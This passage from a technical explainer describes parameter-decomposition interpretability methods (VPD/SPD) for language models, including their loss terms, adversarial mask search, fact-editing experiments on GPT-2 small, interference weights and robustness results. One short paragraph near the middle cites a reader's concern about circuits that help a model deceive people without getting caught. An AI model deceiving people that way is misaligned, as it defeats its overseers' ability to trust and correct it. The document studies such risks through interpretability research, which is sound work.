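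L_faithfulness = (1/N) Σ_l Σ_ij (W^l_ij − Σ_c u^l_c,i v^l_c,j)².

Here l runs over the matrices, i and j over their rows and columns, and N is the total number of weights.

This makes the gap small but not zero. VPD closes it by giving each matrix a remainder, Δ^l = W^l − Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ, so that the subcomponents and the remainder sum exactly to W^l. The remainder can have any rank, so it could hold much of the model's computation. To prevent this, Bushnaq and colleagues fix its importance at 0 at every position. Its mask can then take any value from 0 to 1, and training penalises a remainder whose removal changes the output. Because the output losses never reach zero in practice, they also penalise the remainder's size directly with L_Δ, which has the same formula as L_faithfulness. Before the main training, they adjust the subcomponents for 400 steps solely to shrink the remainder.

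By the end of training, the average squared entry of the remainder was 2.4 × 10⁻⁶, so a typical weight was off by about 0.0015. Dropping the remainder and keeping every subcomponent whole raised the language model's loss from 2.71 to 2.72. Because of its large coefficient, L_Δ still contributed about 24.0 of the final training loss of 24.6, so the total is a poor guide to how well the ablated model reproduces the outputs.

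### A lookup table that passes the simple tests

An exact sum still leaves countless ways to split the weights, so we also have to test the parts. The obvious test keeps only what the predictor marks as important and compares the outputs:

L_recon = D(f(x | W), f(x | W_g)),

where W_g is the set of weights we get by making every mask equal to its importance, and D is the KL divergence. This test is too weak, and the lookup table mentioned earlier shows why.

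The table has one component θ_x for each training input x, with f(x | θ_x) = f(x | θ), where θ is all the model's weights. The leftover component is θ − Σ_x θ_x. We mark θ_x as important only on x, and the leftover component as unimportant on every input.

This decomposition passes the test perfectly with one component per input, which is as sparse as a decomposition can be. The leftover counts as an ordinary component, so even the penalty on Δ doesn't affect it. But, as Bushnaq and colleagues point out, we can invent every θ_x without looking inside the model, so we learn nothing from these components about how it works.

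Random masks do catch it. The loss is

L_stochastic = (1/B) Σ_b D(f(x_b | W), f(x_b | W′(r))),

where B is the number of texts in the batch and every r is a random number between 0 and 1. Take the model from earlier that multiplies its input by 5, and suppose it has 1,000 training inputs. The table then has 1,000 components of 5 and a leftover of −4,995. On any input, one component stays intact and the other 999 get random masks, as does the leftover. The ablated model still multiplies by 5 on average, but in a typical run the leftover's mask alone shifts that number by about 1,400.

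Training could replace one general part of the model with several narrow ones. This is a more realistic danger than a complete lookup table, which VPD could not store because it has only 38,912 subcomponents and its training covers about 13 billion token positions.

### Does a bigger decomposition split the same parts further?

This is feature splitting, which is common in methods that decompose activations. One such method is the transcoder, a network trained to reproduce an MLP's output from the MLP's input. A transcoder has many hidden units, called latents, but only a few are active at a time. A per-layer transcoder reproduces the output of one MLP, while the latents of a cross-layer transcoder also help reproduce the MLP outputs of later layers.

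Suppose a matrix passes two-dimensional vectors on unchanged, and these vectors point in 100 directions spread evenly over a half circle. A transcoder could assign a latent to each direction and then need only one latent per vector, whereas an exact split of the matrix needs two pieces. Rank-one pieces could do the same as the transcoder, because for a unit vector d, the piece d dᵀ returns any vector along d unchanged. Under random masks, however, the other 99 pieces are on at about half strength, and the output is about 25 times too large. Adding a leftover would correct the sum, but the output would then vary widely with the leftover's mask, as it did with the lookup table.

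To test this on the four-layer language model, Bushnaq and colleagues trained VPD with half, one, two and four times the main run's 38,912 subcomponents. Each run ended with 6,500 to 7,000 alive, meaning active at least once per million tokens. Sparsity and reconstruction also stayed about the same, so the extra subcomponents were unused. Transcoders, by contrast, used nearly all their latents whether they had about 4,000 or 32,000.

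(For the main run, the researchers also give a count of 9,972 live subcomponents, defined as those with an average importance above one in a million. Such an average requires activity on at least one token in a million, so the lower count must ignore small importances or leave out some matrices.)

They then checked whether the larger decompositions contained several near-copies of the same part. They counted two parts as a match if the vectors those parts write along had a cosine similarity above 0.5. In the smaller per-layer transcoder, 57.0% of latents had more than one match in the larger one, compared with only 2.7% of subcomponents between the smallest and largest VPD runs.

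The second comparison is weaker evidence than the flat live count. When the researchers repeated VPD with different random seeds, the average similarity between a subcomponent's u vector and its closest counterpart in another run was only 0.48. Many subcomponents may therefore have no match in that run, which would keep the number of subcomponents with several matches low even if splitting occurs.

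### Masking one matrix, all of them or a random subset

We also have to decide how many matrices to mask in one run. Masking them all multiplies every subcomponent in the model by a random number, which makes the training signal noisy. In the SPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues therefore add a layerwise loss, which masks one matrix at a time and keeps the original weights everywhere else:

L_layerwise = (1/L) Σ_l D(f(x | W), f(x | W¹, …, W′^l, …, W^L)),

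where L is the number of matrices. If the subcomponents sum to the weights, masking one matrix is a special case of masking them all, with every other r set to 1. Adding this loss therefore shouldn't much change which decomposition is best. In practice, training on both losses worked better than training on either alone.

The layerwise loss needs a separate run for each matrix, or 24 runs per training step for the four-layer model. VPD gets a similar variety from a single run. At each token position, it draws a number k from 1 to 24, picks k matrices at random and masks only those. Drawing k first makes the extreme cases common. VPD has a 1 in 24 chance of masking a single matrix at any position, and the same chance of masking all of them. If it tossed a coin for each matrix instead, all 24 would be masked together at only about one position in 17 million.

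### Two facts in GPT-2 small

Christensen and Smith began masking random subsets of matrices for a different reason. They wanted to study GPT-2 small on just two sentences that it completes correctly: "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". The model needs only a small fraction of its weights for these, and training started to use the rest for new computation.

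Training could, for example, create a few subcomponents in the last layer that write "golf" or "basketball" directly into the residual stream. Every earlier subcomponent could then have an importance of 0. Christensen and Smith often saw this pattern in the decompositions that went wrong, with many active subcomponents in the last layer and very few elsewhere.

In principle, the losses already covered rule out invented subcomponents, because the sum constraint requires something to cancel them and random masks should expose the cancellation. But training balances the losses against each other, so it can produce a much sparser decomposition that has some error. In a large dataset, the invented subcomponents would also cause errors on other texts, but a dataset of two sentences has hardly any other texts on which they could fail.

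The partial loss makes such a shortcut much harder to use:

L_partial = D(f(x | W), f(x | W^l for l outside M, W′^l for l in M)),

where M is a random subset of the decomposed matrices. Suppose M contains the early layers but not the last one. The last layer then has its original weights, which need information about the athlete from earlier layers. If the decomposition has marked everything there as unimportant, that information is missing and the prediction fails. If M contains only the last layer, the invented subcomponents have to work alongside earlier layers that still do their original job, and the two may clash. Christensen and Smith used one partial loss with random masks and another with masks equal to the importance values, and gave each 100 times the weight of its counterpart that masks everything.

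The resulting decomposition had 96 active subcomponents in total. In the first layer's MLP, two of them were active only on the Kobe Bryant sentence, at the tokens "obe" and "Bryant", and one was active only at "Woods". To test whether these mattered to GPT-2 itself, the researchers edited its original weights:

W ← W − (ûᵀ W v̂) û v̂ᵀ,

where û and v̂ are the subcomponent's two vectors rescaled to length 1. After this edit, reading a vector along v̂ no longer makes the matrix write anything along û.

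Each edit made the correct sport much less likely for the targeted athlete and had little effect on the other. For Kobe Bryant, the effect was largest when they suppressed the directions for both "obe" and "Bryant". They suggest that "Kobe" is strongly associated with basketball on its own, while "Tiger" usually isn't a name. They also checked the edits on 100 other facts generated by a language model and report that unrelated examples were largely unaffected.

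Christensen and Smith conclude that some facts may originate as early as the first MLP. They ran causal tracing, which corrupts the name in the input and measures how much of the answer returns when one layer's original activations are restored. The results suggested that the fact could be edited anywhere in the first six MLPs. However, GPT-2 still predicted the sport when they zeroed the entire MLP layer where editing worked best, so the model doesn't necessarily store a fact where we can edit it.

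The same caution applies to the researchers' own edits. Suppressing a direction at "Woods" in the first MLP might remove the link to golf, but it might also stop the model recognising the name. Setting the whole first MLP to zero can't show which happened, because it breaks the model. The researchers note that the edited model still answers "Tiger Woods" when asked for the most famous athlete in golf. But that question doesn't contain "Woods", so the edit would have little effect in either case. Asking the edited model for a different fact about Woods would be a better test.

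Two sentences are also too few to show what a subcomponent represents. One that is active at "Woods" and nowhere in the Kobe Bryant sentence could represent Tiger Woods, golfers, surnames or trees. The experiment does show that training on a narrow dataset can produce subcomponents that perform computation the original model doesn't, and that the usual losses may not prevent this.

### Charging for importance at every position

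All the losses so far would accept an importance of 1 for every subcomponent, so VPD also penalises importance at each position:

L_importance = (1/BT) Σ_b Σ_t Σ_l Σ_c |g(b, t, l, c)|^p,

where T is the number of positions in a text. A subcomponent that matters at 100 positions costs 100 times as much as one that matters at a single position.

The exponent p determines how the penalty treats small importances:

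| Importance | Penalty at p = 2 | Penalty at p = 1 | Penalty at p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With p = 2, ten subcomponents with an importance of 0.1 add only a tenth as much to the penalty as one with an importance of 1, so many small values can remain. With p = 0.4, they add four times as much. A low exponent brings the penalty closer to L0, the number of subcomponents with any importance at all, which is what we want to minimise.

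However, low exponents make training harder, so Bushnaq and colleagues start at p = 2 and lower it steadily to 0.4 over the 400,000 steps, passing p = 1 at step 250,000. L0 starts high and falls as p does.

In a sparse autoencoder, a sparsity penalty with an exponent p above 1 would encourage feature splitting. If p = 2, a feature with an activation of 1 adds 1 to the penalty, while two copies with activations of 0.5 add only 0.5 in total. In the SPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues explain why splitting doesn't reduce the penalty on importances. If we cut an important subcomponent in half, both halves are still necessary for the output, so each has an importance of about 1 and the penalty doubles.

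The weight of this penalty usually needs careful tuning. If it is too low, too many subcomponents are important at once, and if it is too high, the decomposition collapses and no longer reproduces the outputs. Bushnaq and colleagues expect that any weight above zero would be enough in an ideal setting with no noise or interference from unused parts, because even a tiny penalty would favour the sparsest of the decompositions that reproduce the outputs perfectly.

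### Charging more for frequent use

The importance penalty still allows one subcomponent to do two unrelated jobs. Two rank-one pieces can add up to another rank-one piece, for example when they write along the same direction. If the model never needs both at the same position, merging them doesn't increase the penalty. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this in some decompositions, where a subcomponent seemed to do one job when its reading was strongly positive and another when it was strongly negative.

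They also cite a theoretical network that fits 64 circuits into layers 21 neurons wide and uses one circuit at a time. Its circuits can be merged in groups of eight, each group forming a single rank-one piece, and separating them would not lower the importance penalty.

VPD adds a penalty that grows slightly faster than a subcomponent's frequency of use:

L_frequency = (1/BT) Σ_l Σ_c s log₂(1 + s), where s = Σ_b Σ_t |g(b, t, l, c)|^p.

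When importances are all 0 or 1, s is the number of positions in the batch where the subcomponent matters. A VPD batch has 32,768 positions. A subcomponent that matters at half of them has s = 16,384, and log₂(1 + s) is about 14. If we split it into two subcomponents that each matter at a different quarter of the positions, each has s = 8,192, and log₂(1 + s) is about 13.

| Subcomponents | L_importance | L_frequency |
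|---|---|---|
| One, important at half of the positions | 0.5 | 0.5 × 14 = 7 |
| Two, important at separate quarters | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 | 2 × 0.25 × 13 = 6.5 |
| Two, important at the same half | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 2 × 0.5 × 14 = 14 |

The split saves half a unit if the two jobs occur at different positions, and doubles both penalties if they don't. This reward for splitting should not bring back feature splitting, because random masks will reveal the error if we cut one general mechanism into two pieces and treat each as mattering at different positions.

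The penalty's reward for splitting a subcomponent depends on the batch size. A subcomponent that matters once in every batch adds 1 × log₂ 2 = 1 to the penalty per batch, before dividing by the number of positions. Splitting it into two that alternate between batches leaves the penalty unchanged. The penalty therefore does little to separate jobs that each come up less than once in 32,768 positions.

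Bushnaq and colleagues chose the logarithm largely by trial and error, but they also justify it in terms of description length. The idea is that we need to write down a frequently used subcomponent more precisely, because any rounding error does harm at every position where it matters. With b bits per number, the rounding error δ is proportional to 2^(−b). Suppose it increases the KL divergence by an amount proportional to δⁿ at each position where the subcomponent matters, and has no effect elsewhere. If the subcomponent matters at s positions and we want the total damage to stay below a fixed limit, we need

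b > (1/n) log₂ s + a constant.

For example, if n = 2, a subcomponent that matters at 16,384 positions needs six more bits per number than one that matters at four. Multiplying the bits by how often we use them gives a total that grows like s log₂ s.

The argument assumes that rounding does the same damage for every subcomponent, which is unlikely to be exactly true. It also measures the length of the weights' description, and weights with a short description can still perform a computation that is hard to understand. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general measure of how simple a subcomponent's computation is.

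The frequency penalty probably affects the loss more than the plain penalty does, despite its smaller coefficient. At the end of training, the two penalties totaled 1,102 per position, with the frequency penalty already halved. On average, only 205 subcomponents had a non-zero importance at a position, so the plain penalty can account for at most about 205 of that total.

### Parts that the model uses all the time

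These penalties separate two mechanisms by using the positions where the model uses only one of them. A mechanism that is active nearly everywhere can still be found. For example, the query subcomponent 1.attn.q:316 is important on nearly every token, and the key subcomponent 1.attn.k:329 is important on 99.8% of tokens. Together they make several heads attend to recent tokens.

Keeping the components faithful is harder when one matrix contains several mechanisms that are always in use. Suppose a matrix contains mechanisms A and B, each needed at a fraction f of positions, independently of the other. A correct decomposition has one subcomponent for each mechanism, with a combined importance penalty of 2f. An incorrect decomposition has two subcomponents that each mix A and B, so both are important wherever either mechanism is needed.

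| Share of positions where each is needed | Penalty, correct split | Penalty, mixed split | Saving from the correct split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.02 | 0.0398 | 50% |
| 50% | 1 | 1.5 | 33% |
| 90% | 1.8 | 1.98 | 9% |
| 99% | 1.98 | 1.9998 | 1% |
| 100% | 2 | 2 | 0% |

One of VPD's developers says the method would have trouble separating many circuits in the same layer if the model used all of them at every position of every prompt. In theory, it should separate two very common circuits as long as their use isn't perfectly correlated, because the correct split has a lower loss, but he doesn't know whether training would find that split.

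He was responding to a reader who argued that the most important circuits to interpret are probably useful on many tokens. The reader's example was circuits that help a model deceive people without getting caught, which might be rare during initial training on ordinary text but active much more often after later training.

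## How hard should the search for damaging ablations be?

SPD checks its importance values with random masks, so it mostly tests how the ablated model behaves on average. The strict criterion also requires the output to be preserved under the worst permitted combination of masks. When Bushnaq and colleagues moved from toy models to language models, they found that training without an adversary left mask combinations that made the ablated model worse than random guessing. VPD therefore uses an optimiser to search for them during training. It is hard to say how thorough this search should be, because an unlimited search also rejects decompositions that seem right.

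### What random masks miss

Suppose 10,000 subcomponents have an importance of 0 at some token position. Half of them each add 0.001 to the output and the other half each subtract 0.001, so together they contribute nothing. Under random masks, their sum varies with a standard deviation of 0.001 × √(10,000/12), or about 0.03. If we remove only the 5,000 that subtract, the output rises by 5, about 170 times that standard deviation.

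Drawing more random masks hardly helps find damaging ablations. VPD's training covers about 13 billion token positions, and even with a separate draw at each one, the largest change we would expect to see in all of training is about 0.19.

Training on random masks alone also never tests a much simpler case, which is setting every source r (the random number behind a mask) to 0 so that only what the predictor marks as important is kept. A user would probably try this first, but SPD draws each r separately, so with 38,912 subcomponents the average r is practically always within 0.01 of 0.5. Bushnaq and colleagues trained a control decomposition the same way as the main one but without the adversarial loss. It reproduced the model much less well, and the gap was widest when r was small.

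### Merging explanations of different inputs

The main argument for worst-case robustness is that we want to combine explanations. Suppose the components in a set S₁ explain the model's output on an input x₁, and those in S₂ explain its output on x₂. If we keep both sets, the model should still give the right output on both inputs:

f(x₁ | Σ_{i∈S₁} θ_i) ≈ f(x₁ | Σ_{i∈S₁∪S₂} θ_i)

f(x₂ | Σ_{i∈S₂} θ_i) ≈ f(x₂ | Σ_{i∈S₁∪S₂} θ_i)

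Here θ_i stands for the weights of component i, and S₁∪S₂ contains everything in either set.

The earlier split of a weight of 5 into P = 5, Q = 5 and R = −5 violates this condition, because keeping P and Q without R makes the model multiply by 10. The lookup table of training examples fails in the same way on a larger scale.

A decomposition that meets the strict criterion always meets this condition. On x₁, for example, it allows us to set the mask of every component in S₂ to 1 and leave the masks of all other unimportant components at 0.

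The set of important subcomponents differs between token positions and averages 205 of VPD's roughly 10,000 live subcomponents. To explain a behaviour that occurs in many texts, we would have to join the sets from many positions, and the joined set would have to work at every one of them. Joining enough sets would eventually include all the live subcomponents and give back nearly the original model. The risky cases are therefore joined sets of intermediate size, which include subcomponents that are idle at a given position but leave out others that would have cancelled their effects.

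### Training against an optimiser

The adversarial loss replaces random sources with the worst ones:

L_adversarial = max_r (1/B) Σ_b D(f(x_b | W), f(x_b | W′(r))).

We can't compute this maximum exactly, so VPD approximates it with projected gradient ascent. Each update moves the sources in the direction that increases the loss, then moves any source that has left the range from 0 to 1 back to the nearest end of it. One training step works as follows:

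1. Take a new batch of 64 texts and predict the importance values.
2. Compute the masks, m = g + (1 − g)r, from the sources left over from the previous batch.
3. Run the masked model and measure the KL divergence from the original output.
4. Update every source to increase this divergence.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with the new sources.
6. Run the masked model a third time. Use the result to update the sources once more, and to update the subcomponents and the predictor in the direction that reduces the damage.

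The optimiser also sets the mask for each matrix's remainder, the difference between the original weights and the sum of the subcomponents. As with the random masks, VPD masks only a random subset of the matrices in each run.

Keeping the sources from one batch to the next saves a lot of compute, since each update needs a forward and backward pass through the masked model. Restarting the sources on every batch and updating them 20 times would take 8 million updates over the 400,000 training steps. VPD makes 1.2 million, and each one builds on those before it.

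However, the sources can get stuck during training at a point where no small change to them does more damage, even though much worse masks exist elsewhere. A low adversarial loss would then be weak evidence that no mask does serious damage. For evaluation, Bushnaq and colleagues therefore start with fresh sources on every batch and update them more times. The divergence was 0.57 with the persistent sources at the end of training and 0.93 with fresh ones. Some of that gap may come from masking only a subset of the matrices during training.

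Bushnaq and colleagues keep the random masks alongside the adversarial ones mainly to prevent training from stalling early on. The random masks also stop training from improving the worst case at the expense of the average case.

### Sharing sources to separate flaws from noise

If an optimiser can choose any masks for any text, the test will reject decompositions we would want to accept. In theoretical models of superposition, the interference from idle circuits stays small because its signs are unrelated and the contributions largely cancel. But an optimiser could remove only the circuits that subtract from the output on a given text, leaving the rest to add up, as in the example with 10,000 subcomponents. The same arithmetic applies whether the small contributions are interference between real circuits or spurious pieces produced by training.

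The contributions' behaviour on other texts can distinguish the two cases. Invented pieces that cancel tend to be a systematic flaw, so the same masks do damage on many texts. With interference, a subcomponent may add to the output on one text and subtract from it on the next. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore want the optimiser to use one set of sources for many texts.

For the same example, the table gives the average rise in the output when an optimiser chooses which of the 10,000 subcomponents to remove.

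| Positions that share one set of sources | Signs vary at random between positions | Each subcomponent has the same sign everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 5 |
| 65,536 | 0.016 | 5 |

When the optimiser shares one ablation across 65,536 positions, it can hardly exploit the random signs, because removing a subcomponent raises the output at about half of the positions and lowers it at the other half. The output at a single position would still move up or down by about 0.05. If a flaw shifts the output in the same direction at every position, the optimiser can exploit it just as well with a shared ablation as with separate ones.

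Positions that share a source can still have different masks, because each mask also depends on the subcomponent's importance at that position. For example, if two positions share r = 0 for a subcomponent that is important at the first and unimportant at the second, its mask is 1 at the first and 0 at the second. However, the optimiser can't choose a different source for each of these positions.

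Bushnaq and colleagues would ideally use one set of sources for the whole dataset, but that would take too much compute. Their evaluation instead uses one source per subcomponent for a whole batch. That makes 38,936 numbers to choose, including those for the 24 remainders.

In training, by contrast, each of the 64 places in the batch has its own source for every subcomponent at every position, about 1.3 billion in total. The sources carry over between training steps, but the text in each place changes at every step. An update typically moves a source by about 0.01, so the three updates in a training step move it by about 0.03. Going from one end of the range to the other takes about 33 steps and as many different texts. Carrying the sources over therefore probably limits fitting to single texts, as sharing is supposed to, although Bushnaq and colleagues present it mainly as a way to save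 compute.

They justify sharing with an example from model editing. Suppose we want a model to forget some biology, so we remove subcomponents that matter only in biology texts. The model should behave as before on other subjects. Our choice of subcomponents is very unlikely to match the random interference in, say, a particular text about football, and if it did, the edit would harm the model's behaviour only on that text. If the decomposition has a systematic flaw, however, the edit could change the model's behaviour on many unrelated texts.

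The weak point in this argument is the assumption that interference has random signs. Activation vectors often share some direction across most positions. If an idle subcomponent's reading direction v overlaps slightly with that direction, the reading v·x has the same sign nearly everywhere. Shared sources can exploit this interference just as they exploit a flaw. That may be the right result by the logic of the biology example, because such masks would damage many texts. But a poor score under shared sources therefore doesn't prove that the decomposition includes something that isn't in the model.

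### Interference in a trained model

The case against complete robustness rests on theoretical models, so it matters whether trained transformers contain this kind of interference. Olah, Turner and Conerly studied it in toy models and argue, in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (2025), that it is a central obstacle to going from explaining single examples to explaining a whole model. Anthropic researchers then found specific cases in a trained transformer, which they describe in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2026).

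They trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and multiplied its matrices together to get a direct weight between each pair of endpoints (tokens, positions, transcoder latents and output logits). This gives about 331 million "virtual weights", which they scored for effectiveness and helpfulness. A weight's effectiveness is an estimate of how much removing it changes the output probabilities. Its helpfulness is how much removing it raises the loss, so a harmful weight has a negative score. They define interference weights as those that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

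Effectiveness has the formula

½ E[Var_p(a)],

where a lists the weight's contributions to the logits, p is the model's probability for each token, and E averages over the text. This is a second-order estimate of the KL divergence, which avoids the problem that the first-order estimate is always zero. Suppose a weight adds 1 to one token's logit. If that token has a probability of 0.1, the weight scores ½ × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.045. If the probability is 0.0001, it scores 0.00005. A large weight can therefore have almost no effect if it votes for a token that was never plausible.

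The clearest example is the token "IN" in the middle of "ACETYLCHOLINE". Its largest virtual weight to any output token raises the score of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so the weight makes the prediction worse whenever it affects the output. The weight's effectiveness is about a thousandth that of the best weights from the same token, because other parts of the model outweigh it.

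A stronger search makes explanations longer. Suppose the direct weight adds 3 to the logit of "utions" and 100 subcomponents each subtract 0.2, for a total of −17. The right token has a logit of 5. Random masks roughly halve the total for "utions" to about −8.5, which is still far below 5. Removing all 100 subcomponents and keeping the direct weight raises it to 3, which would give "utions" a probability of 12% if these were the only two tokens. To hold its logit at −5 or below in the worst case, we would have to call 40 of the 100 subcomponents important. The explanation of one prediction would then include 40 subcomponents for suppressing a token that the full model already gives almost no probability.

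Bushnaq and colleagues accept that idle circuits are slightly involved in the output. They argue that leaving these circuits out is usually worthwhile because the description stays mostly faithful and becomes much shorter. That seems reasonable for someone who wants to know why the model chose "E", but less so for someone who plans to remove parts of the model and needs to know what had been suppressing "utions".

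The virtual weights don't divide cleanly into useful ones and interference. For "IN", effectiveness varies over ten orders of magnitude with no gap. Across the model, the most effective weights are helpful, but those in the middle of the range are a mix of helpful and harmful. Finding out whether a single weight helps takes a lot of text, since most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others. The researchers used a billion tokens for a random sample of the weights. This supports the use of shared sources, because the sign of a small contribution on one text is weak evidence of its sign in general.

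Much of the interference can also be removed with little effect on the loss. Deleting the least effective 70% of the virtual weights raised the loss by only 0.01, and deleting 85% raised it by 0.07. But the researchers deleted the weights in order from least to most effective, and an adversary could instead choose weights that all push the same logit in the same direction. Effectiveness grows with the square of a contribution, so if 5,000 such weights contribute equally, their joint effectiveness is roughly 5,000 times the sum of their separate scores. A weight that has a negligible score by itself can therefore still be part of a harmful combination.

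The Transformer Circuits Thread study predicts similar interference between the components that APD and VPD find. This gives some support to the argument against complete robustness, but the study doesn't measure how much of VPD's adversarial loss comes from interference.

### How robust is the decomposition?

Bushnaq and colleagues tested the finished decomposition on 128 texts of 512 tokens each, using fresh sources shared across the whole batch. The last column converts the divergence into the average factor by which the ablated model multiplies a token's probability. This average is geometric and weighted by the original model's probabilities.

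| Adversarial updates | KL divergence | Factor applied to a token's probability |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| 40 | 1.35 | 0.26 |
| 80 | 3.84 | 0.02 |
| 160 | 25.3 | 10⁻¹¹ |
| 320 | 40.2 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ |

For comparison, a model that gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of about 8. The ablated model is still better than that after 80 updates, but after 160 it is far worse, because it gives likely tokens almost no probability.

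Bushnaq and colleagues call the decomposition somewhat robust to about 20 optimiser updates and not at all robust to 160. They were surprised that the ablated model's text wasn't entirely nonsensical after 20 updates. They point out that the optimiser can only change subcomponents predicted to be unimportant.

The results at 160 and 320 updates are unlikely to be noise in single texts. The optimiser had to find one set of 38,936 sources that did damage on average over 65,536 positions, and the earlier table suggests that randomly signed interference offers little to exploit at that scale. But the table's calculation only added up contributions. In a real network, a small disturbance in an early layer can push the inputs to later layers outside their normal range, where idle subcomponents may respond strongly. This could explain the jump from 3.84 to 25.3. We would need to inspect the masks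 to find out whether they expose invented subcomponents, consistent interference or a chain of errors through the layers.

The number of updates is also a poor unit for measuring robustness, because the damage a given number of updates does depends on the optimiser. As a rule of thumb, Bushnaq and colleagues keep the number of updates times the step size at about 2, so 20 updates would have a step size of 0.1 and 320 would have a step size of about 0.006. The longer search would adjust the sources more finely without moving them further in total. A better optimiser might do the same damage in 20 updates as theirs does in 160. Bushnaq and colleagues describe their optimiser as relatively primitive and expect that training could make decompositions substantially more robust.

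### Robust to which ablations?

Bushnaq and colleagues say they have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough. As a practical standard, they propose asking which ablations we would realistically perform and which texts we would study afterwards. The decomposition is good enough if those ablations are unlikely to be among the harmful ones. A few failures may not matter, as long as the edited model behaves as expected on nearly all inputs.

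This standard depends on what people will later do with the decomposition, but we can apply it in advance if we know what kind of ablation they will perform. Merging explanations is the easiest case, because the merging condition specifies which subcomponents to keep. We could join the important sets from 2, 10 or 100 positions, run the model with each joined set and measure the divergence. Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure whether their decomposition is robust enough to merge explanations, and this test would address that question much more directly than the number of adversarial updates does. They also suggest concentrating the adversarial search on sums of subcomponents that are important elsewhere in the batch, which would train the decomposition for this use.

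We could run a similar test on edits by topic. We would choose 100 topics, remove the subcomponents specific to each one in turn, and measure how much the output changes on texts about the other 99. This would give a failure rate for edits of that type, even though we don't know which topic a future user will choose. It would be weak evidence about other types of edit.

The standard is much harder to apply when an optimiser chooses the ablation. Harmful combinations are rare, but they are unlikely to be chosen only if the choice is unrelated to the model's weak points. A researcher might search for the smallest set of subcomponents that still produces a certain word, or for the ablation that best suppresses some behaviour. Such a search can select a harmful combination because it scores well. Bushnaq and colleagues had this problem when they pruned a pronoun prediction without adversarial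 masks, and the resulting account failed after only four adversarial updates.

For these uses, the decomposition should withstand a search at least as strong as the one the researcher will run. Pruning a single prediction takes 2,000 optimisation steps in the VPD report. Those steps serve a different goal from adversarial updates, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but 20 updates is a weak search by comparison. Running the edited model on a large sample of unrelated texts afterwards can show whether the chosen ablation is safe on those texts, but it can't certify the decomposition for untried edits.

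## How do the decompositions perform on language models?

VPD's decomposition of the four-layer model has 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 are alive. At each token position, an average of 205 have an importance above 0. That is 2.1% of the live subcomponents, or about 8.5 per matrix, whereas splitting one of these matrices exactly can require 768 pieces. A subcomponent contains 1,536 numbers in an attention matrix and 3,840 in an MLP matrix, so the 205 together contain between 1% and 3% as many numbers as the weights they describe.

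The layers differ a lot. The second layer has 848 live subcomponents and uses 19 per position, while the last has 3,472 and uses 92.

### How much of the model's performance remains?

Bushnaq and colleagues tested how well these subcomponents reproduce the model by measuring its loss on new text under several kinds of mask. They left out the remainder, which is the small difference between the original weights and the sum of the subcomponents.

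| Masks | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| Every subcomponent whole | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Keep only importances above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Keep only importances above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Masks equal to the importances | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Keep only importances above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

A loss of 2.71 means the model gives the actual next token a geometric average probability of about 6.7%. This falls to about 5.0% when the masks equal the importances.

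The last column shows how much of its training compute the original model needed to reach each loss. The model trained for 100,000 steps and reached a loss of 2.99 after about 9,400, so a decomposition with that loss recovers 9.4% of the compute.

These percentages look much worse than the losses because language models improve quickly at first and then very slowly. Raising the loss from 2.71 to 2.72 lowers the percentage by 18 points, while raising it from 2.94 to 3.02 lowers it by only 4. The percentages are probably slightly too high. The model's learning rate fell gradually over the full run, and a model trained on a schedule of only 9,400 steps would usually reach a lower loss than this one had at that point.

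Bushnaq and colleagues found a published figure for recovered compute for only one other method. A sparse autoencoder with 16 million latents recovered 10% of GPT-4's compute when it replaced the activations at a single layer. VPD's 8% to 27% covers all the decomposed matrices at once, but the researchers caution that the comparison assumes both models used their training compute about equally well.

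Random masks give a better loss (2.84) than keeping only the important subcomponents (2.94), because random masks leave the unimportant subcomponents on at half strength on average. The gap suggests that these subcomponents contribute a little.

### What each score tests

A bad decomposition could pass most of these evaluations, so we have to read them together.

| Evaluation | What it tests | How a bad decomposition could pass |
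|---|---|---|
| Every mask set to 1 | Whether the subcomponents sum to the weights | Use any exact split, even an arbitrary one |
| Masks equal to the importances, or rounded | Whether the important subcomponents are enough by themselves | Train on this score and invent subcomponents that produce the right output |
| Random masks | Whether the output survives typical ablations | Use many small pieces whose errors average out |
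| Adversarial masks | Whether the output survives the worst ablation the optimiser finds | Exploit a weak optimiser |
| L0 | How short the explanations are | Call every subcomponent unimportant |

Bushnaq and colleagues treat the adversarial loss and L0 as the most important scores. They consider tests with random masks harder to cheat than tests with masks equal to the importances, but easier to cheat than tests with adversarial masks. The decomposition passes the adversarial test when the search for damaging masks is short, but fails when it is long.

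VPD never trains with masks equal to the importances, so its loss of 2.99 is a fairly independent check.

### Comparison with transcoders

The main alternative for MLPs is the transcoder, a wide network that reproduces an MLP's output with only a few active hidden units (latents). A transcoder has its own weights, so a latent doesn't have to correspond to any part of the original matrices.

Bushnaq and colleagues first trained transcoders in the usual way to reproduce the MLPs' output vectors. They then replaced all four MLPs at once and measured how much the model's loss rose. At the same sparsity, the loss rose less with VPD than with either per-layer or cross-layer transcoders.

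The result depends on what we count as one active part. VPD describes an MLP using subcomponents in two matrices, whereas a transcoder uses one set of latents. A per-layer latent has 1,536 numbers, fewer than half as many as an MLP subcomponent. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore counted active parts per matrix, active parts per MLP output and active parameters, and VPD did better on all three.

But they acknowledge that this comparison is somewhat unfair, because VPD trains on the model's final output, which the test also measures, while these transcoders trained on something else. So they trained new transcoders on the KL divergence at the output.

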